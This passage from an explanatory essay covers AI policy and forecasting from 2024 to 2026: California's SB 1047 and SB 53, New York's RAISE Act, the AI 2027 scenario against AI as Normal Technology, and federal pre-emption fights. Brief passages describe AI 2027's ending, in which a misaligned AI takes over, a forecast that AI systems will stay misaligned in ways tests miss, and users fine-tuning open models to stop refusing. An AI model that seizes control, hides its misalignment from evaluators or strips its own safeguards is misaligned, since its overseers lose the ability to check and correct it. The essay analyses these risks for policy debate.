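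AI ethics researchers had made this same distraction charge in 2023, but they seem not to have taken a common position on the bill. Some had signed Mozilla's statement on openness before the bill existed, so their signatures don't show which side they took. Wiener replied to Lofgren that California passes laws one subject at a time. About 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature, including ones on deepfakes and automated decisions, and he said some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. In this case at least, a bill about catastrophes didn't stop lawmakers from working on present harms.

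### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic was the only leading lab to come close to endorsing the bill. In July, it refused to support the bill as written and asked for a system based on deterrence (Anthropic, 2024). Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew the best precautions. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first product launch under that policy had exposed many ambiguities.

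Deterrence works less well when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. If a developer is worth $20 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most a fiftieth of the damage, so they have too little reason to prevent it. This is a good argument for letting the state act before anyone is hurt, as the original bill did.

The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. Anthropic had also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and the removal of rules that made cloud companies check their customers, but it got neither. On 21 August Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". He expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted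 that Congress would act in time. OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill the same day. Both companies had signed the extinction statement, so having signed it would not have predicted their positions on the bill.

### Liability for later misuse

Opponents thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that promote open-source AI, compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't prevent someone from using it to write a ransom note. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or attack computer networks. R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

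Anthropic answered the word-processor comparison well in its July letter. It agreed that nobody should blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent it. But it argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help with an attack, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Existing criminal law gives developers little reason to do this, and prison may not deter someone planning mass murder.

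Opponents had a stronger argument when they asked how a developer could know it had done enough. Lofgren pointed out that there were no standard tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm. The bill would have required courts to consider, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with its competitors'. That would have given developers some guidance, but it could also have excused carelessness shared by the whole industry. Bengio and colleagues stressed that the bill did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

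### Open weights

Anthropic's answer works less well for a model that anyone can download, because users can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Lofgren expected the liability to make developers stop releasing such models. That could have hurt the many start-ups and university researchers who relied on Meta's free models, even though the bill put no duties on them. That July, a federal agency had reviewed the evidence and advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

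Some of the other objections were mistaken. Lofgren feared that developers would need a "kill switch" for models that other businesses had built on. Wiener replied that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's control, and the final text applies it only to models the developer controls. a16z warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that limit applied to fine-tuning a covered model, whereas a16z had counted the operations used to train models from scratch.

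Meta's largest open model that summer had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's main threshold of 10^26. a16z cited an estimate that training runs were growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and at that rate Meta's next model would have passed the threshold within a year. The bill would therefore have applied to the next generation of open models but not to existing ones.

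Applied as its supporters intended, SB 1047 would sometimes have prevented a release. If a developer found that cheap fine-tuning made its model able to give competent instructions for making a pandemic virus, it could hardly publish the model and claim to have taken reasonable care. Supporters thought the bill's purpose was to prevent such releases. The opponents' best reply was that nobody had shown any open model to be that dangerous, and that a vague standard would make cautious lawyers block harmless releases too.

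### The rival polls

Newsom could have found a poll to justify either signing or vetoing the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, published its *SB 1047 Survey* in July 2024. Supporters of the bill circulated David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September AIPI ran another poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, and wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the bill.

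| Poll of Californians | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| David Binder Research | 77% | – |
| Rosenblatt, August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that it might drive employers away. The question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or the $100 million threshold. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber promoted the result before publishing the wording.

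Supporters also chose their words carefully. A co-sponsor paid for a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), that described the bill as requiring tests for "catastrophic harm to society" and reasonable safeguards. According to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), 80% of voters polled wanted Newsom to sign it.

The poll by AIPI and Ball is the best guide to public opinion, because people on both sides agreed on the wording and it included both sides' arguments. Even in that poll, support depended on how much respondents were told. The bill led by 37 points when they read a short description, 26 when they chose between fuller arguments, and 15 when they also learned which well-known people were on each side. Wording also changed the answers about who should regulate. Rosenblatt found a two-to-one preference for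 federal over state policy, but when AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to lead and 34% preferred to leave it to the federal government. Most voters probably had no firm opinion about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li and two others for advice. The group recommended making companies more open about their precautions, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around that idea. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

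New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Much like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same developers as SB 53 |
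| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown ability and outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. Its ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days, which Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

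Anthropic, which had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, endorsed SB 53 outright. Anthropic (2025) still preferred a federal law but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, and OpenAI, which had lobbied to soften it, accepted it after Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act. Ball praised SB 53 for its restraint. a16z continued to oppose state laws and hoped for federal pre-emption, a national rule that would bar states from making their own.

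Most of these people and companies could change sides without changing their minds about AI. The new laws required companies to describe their precautions but left out SB 1047's ban on risky releases, which had been at the centre of the disputes over liability and open weights.

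## AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology, 2025 and 2026

Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about how soon AI could do serious damage. In April 2025 two groups published long, opposing answers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how an American company might automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity had, and that people could stay in control of it without drastic measures. *AI 2027* became the best-known short-timeline scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the normal-technology view its name.

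### From longer tasks to a superhuman coder

The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The scenario's forecast for coding starts from a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

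The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since then. In March 2025 it stood at about an hour. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. At a steady four months each, they would take 44 months and end in late 2028. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months

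and end in mid-2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a speed-up of this kind. They thought that by March 2027 AI might complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, and do so 80% of the time, which is a harder test than METR's usual 50%.

In the scenario, that is enough to make a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

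### The multiplier on research speed

AI 2027 gets from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence by having AI speed up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a multiplier, m. If m is 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in this part of the scenario. The overall pace is therefore (m + 1) / 2 times the normal one:

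| Date in the scenario | Multiplier on algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 (superhuman coder) | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, the company in AI 2027 makes 12 months' worth of ordinary progress on algorithms from March to May 2027, 20 in June and July, 25 in August and 150 from September to November. That is 207 months, or about 17 years, of progress in the nine months before superintelligence arrives in December.

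The multiplier is low at first because coding is only part of research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. If coding takes up three-quarters of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes a quarter as long as it did. For a larger speedup, AI also has to get better at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call taste. The rise from 4 to 50 is the most speculative part of the scenario, because experiments need computing power and nobody knows how many of them better taste would make unnecessary.

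Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect such speeds to last. At a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 might halve every 3.65 days instead of every year, but it would perhaps halve only five to ten times before research reached its limits.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its misaligned AI takes over. In the other, the company slows down and solves alignment, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

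### Criticism of the model and the revised dates

One of the first complaints was about the title. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* pointed out that most of the forecasters' own median dates for a superhuman coder were later than 2027, so events might discredit the warning just before people needed it. Kokotajlo's side replied that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year (the mode), though more than half the probability lay after it. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland defended the level of detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He granted that vague statements are more likely to come true, but thought specific ones were worth making even when each is unlikely. His defense of the detail is reasonable, but the critic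 was right about the title, which most people read as a prediction.

The forum writer titotal criticized the scenario's mathematics. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, then infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, and the curve predicts tasks of unlimited length by mid-2028. An unlimited time horizon isn't absurd in itself, since a human engineer who can finish a project of any size has one too. But the predicted date depends heavily on the assumed 10%, which a few years of data can't establish. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, agreed that its original method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what time horizon a fully automated coder would have.

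A graph in the scenario also mistakenly showed a curve that didn't come from an actual run of the model, and the group replaced it in December 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve but 1.04 times the pace of a correct one.

Across all of AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025, the AI 2027 team estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on one coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up research. By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, though China had not merged its AI companies into one national project, which happens in 2026 in the scenario.

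The authors' median dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

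Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. An automated coder, which is an easier milestone, is AI that codes well enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change that April to faster growth in time horizons and to the success of coding agents, which had become widely used.

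In August the group added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's coding. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a u of 20. Growing u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on today's value of u, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated a u of 4 for their company in a survey, which would move the date up to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, would delay it to the spring of 2030.

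The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). They put this five months ahead of the scenario, while the simpler formula behind the table above gives a lead of two or three months. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

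METR's estimate is an uncertain basis for so large a change. METR said it would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a factor of 1.7 by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues treated this as a sign that something was wrong with the model, but had not worked out what. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking the figure that changed the forecasts most, though they don't show that METR was wrong.

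### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to have small effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their claim is that a new capability has to pass through several slow stages before it changes much:

- Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model.
- Innovation turns the method into a product. In slides for a talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of a code editor with AI built in.
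- Adoption is the decision to use the product, as when someone with no training builds a simple app.
- Diffusion is the slow spread through an economy, as organisations change their routines and laws to suit it.

In the classic case, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once they had redesigned the building around many small motors, which took about forty years.

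Suppose a method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a good product, and twenty for an industry to absorb. If AI made invention instant, the total would fall only from 25 years to 23. The same arithmetic limits the scenario's multiplier to 4 when AI has automated coding. The two camps agree that the slowest step limits the overall speed but disagree about which step that is and whether AI can remove it.

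In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do on a task, from power, which is what it can change in the world. People became powerful by building tools and institutions, not by growing larger brains. A system that plans very well still can't move money or run a power station unless somebody connects it to a bank account or a control room. They therefore think people can stay in charge by limiting a system's access, auditing it and keeping the means to shut it down. They expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

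A capable system may gain power through the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this concern by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests, but the result weakens the assumption that AI can't become much more persuasive than humans.

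### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain dangerous AI. Their fullest defence of this position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers were too unpredictable for normal policy.

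"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restricting AI by contrasting it with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, the paper argues, because its core techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restriction delays the spread of AI by only months, a government that relies on it will need ever harsher measures, such as licences for each new model. One discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat even those measures.

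Resilience works regardless of where an attack comes from. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find security holes faster than any person, and these programs have helped defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker who has learned the theory from a chatbot still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill.

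Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of slow adoption makes resilience harder to achieve than it sounds. A hospital may take years to replace vulnerable software, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers skip the slow stages of adoption, that schools and hospitals will be at real risk, and that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience needs. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The dispute is then over how much a few months' delay is worth, which depends on whether defenders use the time to repair their systems.

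These views don't make Narayanan and Kapoor accelerationists. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They also support outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

### What slow adoption can't rule out

The most serious objection to the normal-technology view is that an AI company may be able to invent, build and adopt new AI on its own, in which case the decades that other industries need to adopt it may not matter. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain develops superintelligence while most offices are still learning to use its older products.

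Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design can't remove the external bottlenecks. In their view, a system learns to run a business or treat patients partly by trying, and better design doesn't make the results arrive sooner. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, especially if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated this exception at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. With that exception, the framework doesn't cover the case that Kokotajlo and Lifland are most worried about.

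*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* raises another objection. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to jobs that used their brains, and it asks what they will move to when machines replace brains too. Narayanan's answer, in a comment on a chart showing how much of its research Anthropic had automated, is that people will do whatever is too hard to specify as a task, such as deciding what is worth doing. Narayanan expects AI to take over the rest. This is plausible while AI has poor judgement, but much less so if AI has better judgement than its supervisors, a situation that *AI as Normal Technology* was never meant to cover.

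The view is also hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological" and say that people who adopted it because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. This is consistent, since they had never claimed that models would stop improving. But it also means that impressive models don't count as evidence against the view until they change the economy.

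In the same comment on Anthropic's chart, Narayanan said fully automated self-improvement was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power, because it would remove the human checks he relies on. This is a large area of agreement with his opponents, although Lifland (2026) went much further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and wanted AI research paused as soon as possible.

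### "Common Ground"

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find any. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* came out that November with 11 points of agreement. The statements in it that events can check are these:

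- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will be unable to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI exists, automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately.
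- AI will spread gradually through the economy until then.
- AI will turn out to be at least as important as the internet.
- AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

The first two are only about what may happen, so events could hardly prove them wrong. Benchmark scores are rising quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out that March.

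The third statement had joint support for only a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed to it "only barely" in 2025, and their November 2026 forecasts are hard to reconcile with it.

Both groups also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal. They disagreed about whether a company could build it in a laboratory by automating its own research, or only through long contact with the outside world. Because they expected much the same things before strong AGI arrived, most evidence from 2026 can't show which group is right.

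### The evidence of late 2026

The evidence on time horizons favours Kokotajlo and Lifland. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. It also found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The scenario's assumption that the doublings would speed up looks much more plausible than it did in 2025. Its dates still look early, because at a steady 3.6 months per doubling, a 27-hour horizon would not reach a working year until the autumn of 2028.

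The measurements have become less precise as the time horizons have grown. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for one model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Few of METR's test tasks are that long, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person.

A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked answers than on METR's usual set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. So a model's horizon might be 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the company ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a high benchmark score may be poor evidence of how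 well a model would do a job.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness in real work. The models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings, which suggests that AI still lacked research taste in late 2026. That is compatible with AI 2027, in which taste is the last research skill that AI acquires.

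Software development gives the normal-technology view its best support. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October report of a study in which human review was the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this when AI speeds up one stage of a long process. This evidence doesn't show what happens when AI does the reviewing too, or when a company's customers are its own researchers.

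In mathematics, however, AI produced new results in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). If mathematics counts as science, the joint prediction that AI would still be unable to discover anything new independently in early 2029 failed more than two years early.

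These results show that AI can have original ideas, which is a point in favour of the short-timeline camp. They are weaker evidence about AI research itself, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas an AI researcher has to train models to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and computing power. Progress in mathematics also doesn't depend on persuading customers or redesigning factories, so Narayanan and Kapoor could expect it to be rapid without giving up their view of the economy.

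Economic growth data can't yet show which camp is right. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow gains, but *AI 2027* doesn't describe an economic revolution by late 2026 either, only a stock market boom and trouble for junior programmers. Its intelligence explosion begins inside one company the following year, and growth statistics would be among the last places to show it.

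The pace of research inside the leading companies is a much better test. If AI keeps taking over research tasks and progress keeps speeding up as it does, the external bottlenecks are weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. If companies automate nearly all their tasks and progress levels off, AI 2027's multiplier was too high. METR's estimate for Anthropic favours Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it covers one company at one time, and a factor of two might still count as moderate by the joint article's standard.

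### A third position that needs no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they decline to say when that might happen. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which anyone can do without being able to predict the path of each molecule.

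Most of the book's argument comes from "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky argued that developers can't reliably train a superintelligence to have the goals they want, and that people would lose any conflict with it. Christiano's reply to that essay also applies to the book.

If Yudkowsky and Soares's book is right, most of the quarrel over dates is irrelevant. Superintelligence would be as deadly in 2060 as in 2027 unless somebody had solved alignment in the meantime. Slow progress would give people longer to solve it, but wouldn't make the problem easier.

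This also means that the evidence of 2026 does not test the book's claim, which is about what a superintelligence would do if someone built one. Faster doublings make the warning more urgent and weak results on office work make it less urgent, but people can test the claim directly only by building a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Kokotajlo and colleagues about how much a short delay could achieve. In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain slows down for months, which is long enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to a solution and want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, enforced if necessary by destroying data centres that violate it. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

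Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and they oppose extraordinary interventions such as this kind of ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because very few factories can make advanced chips. That is true today, but a ban would have to become stricter whenever somebody found a way to train the same model with fewer chips.

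## AI risk enters American party politics, 2025 and 2026

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need the support of the United States, and in early 2025 its new government was moving in the opposite direction. Donald Trump set aside Joe Biden's AI policy in his first week back in office. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

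Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance as granting that not "all concerns about safety go out the window". According to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, Vance also said that AI would never replace human beings, and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. Some conservatives later found the industry leaders more believable than Vance.

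The policy's best-known advocate in the White House was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In July 2025 Trump announced an AI Action Plan with three executive orders. According to *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile essay in Dispatches, the orders were meant to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI and prevent "woke AI". Most of this matched Andreessen's accelerationist views, but the order on "woke AI" fitted them less well because it used the government's purchasing power to influence how companies train their models.

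### The attempt to override state laws

State laws were the main remaining obstacle. Nearly 100 were in force by mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more were on the way, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Technology investors wanted federal pre-emption. Its simplest form was a moratorium, which would stop states from regulating AI without replacing their laws with a national rule.

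The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate rules keep most measures that aren't about money out of such bills, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to $500 million of broadband funding. Sacks supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

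Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents of the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that it would undermine laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading defender in the Senate, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed within days. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then moved to strip the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July.

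The 99-1 vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Only one senator voted against the amendment to remove the moratorium, so nearly all of the moratorium's supporters must have voted for removal, presumably because they could see that the moratorium would fail. Many of the 99 could still accept a national law that set federal rules in place of state ones. Cantwell herself said the vote left room for a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

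Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he relied on lawsuits and money. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several instructions:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
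- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that wouldn't promise to stop enforcing such laws.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

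The exceptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The only state law the order named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", the kind of law AI ethics researchers had wanted for years. The order also targeted laws that require developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution, which could threaten the transparency laws the safety camp had won in California and New York. The ethics and safety camps, which had spent 2023 attacking each other, now had the same opponent in Washington.

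The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By June 2026, members of both parties had drafted a bill that would set up a federal framework and override only certain state laws, for a limited time.

### The conservative division

Pre-empting state AI laws was the administration's most accelerationist policy, and it divided Trump's supporters. Investors such as Sacks and Andreessen saw state laws as a burden on start-ups. Republican opponents of the moratorium argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and take power from the states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Protecting state power is an old conservative principle, and the concerns about deepfakes and jobs are complaints about large technology companies,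 which many populists already distrusted for other reasons.

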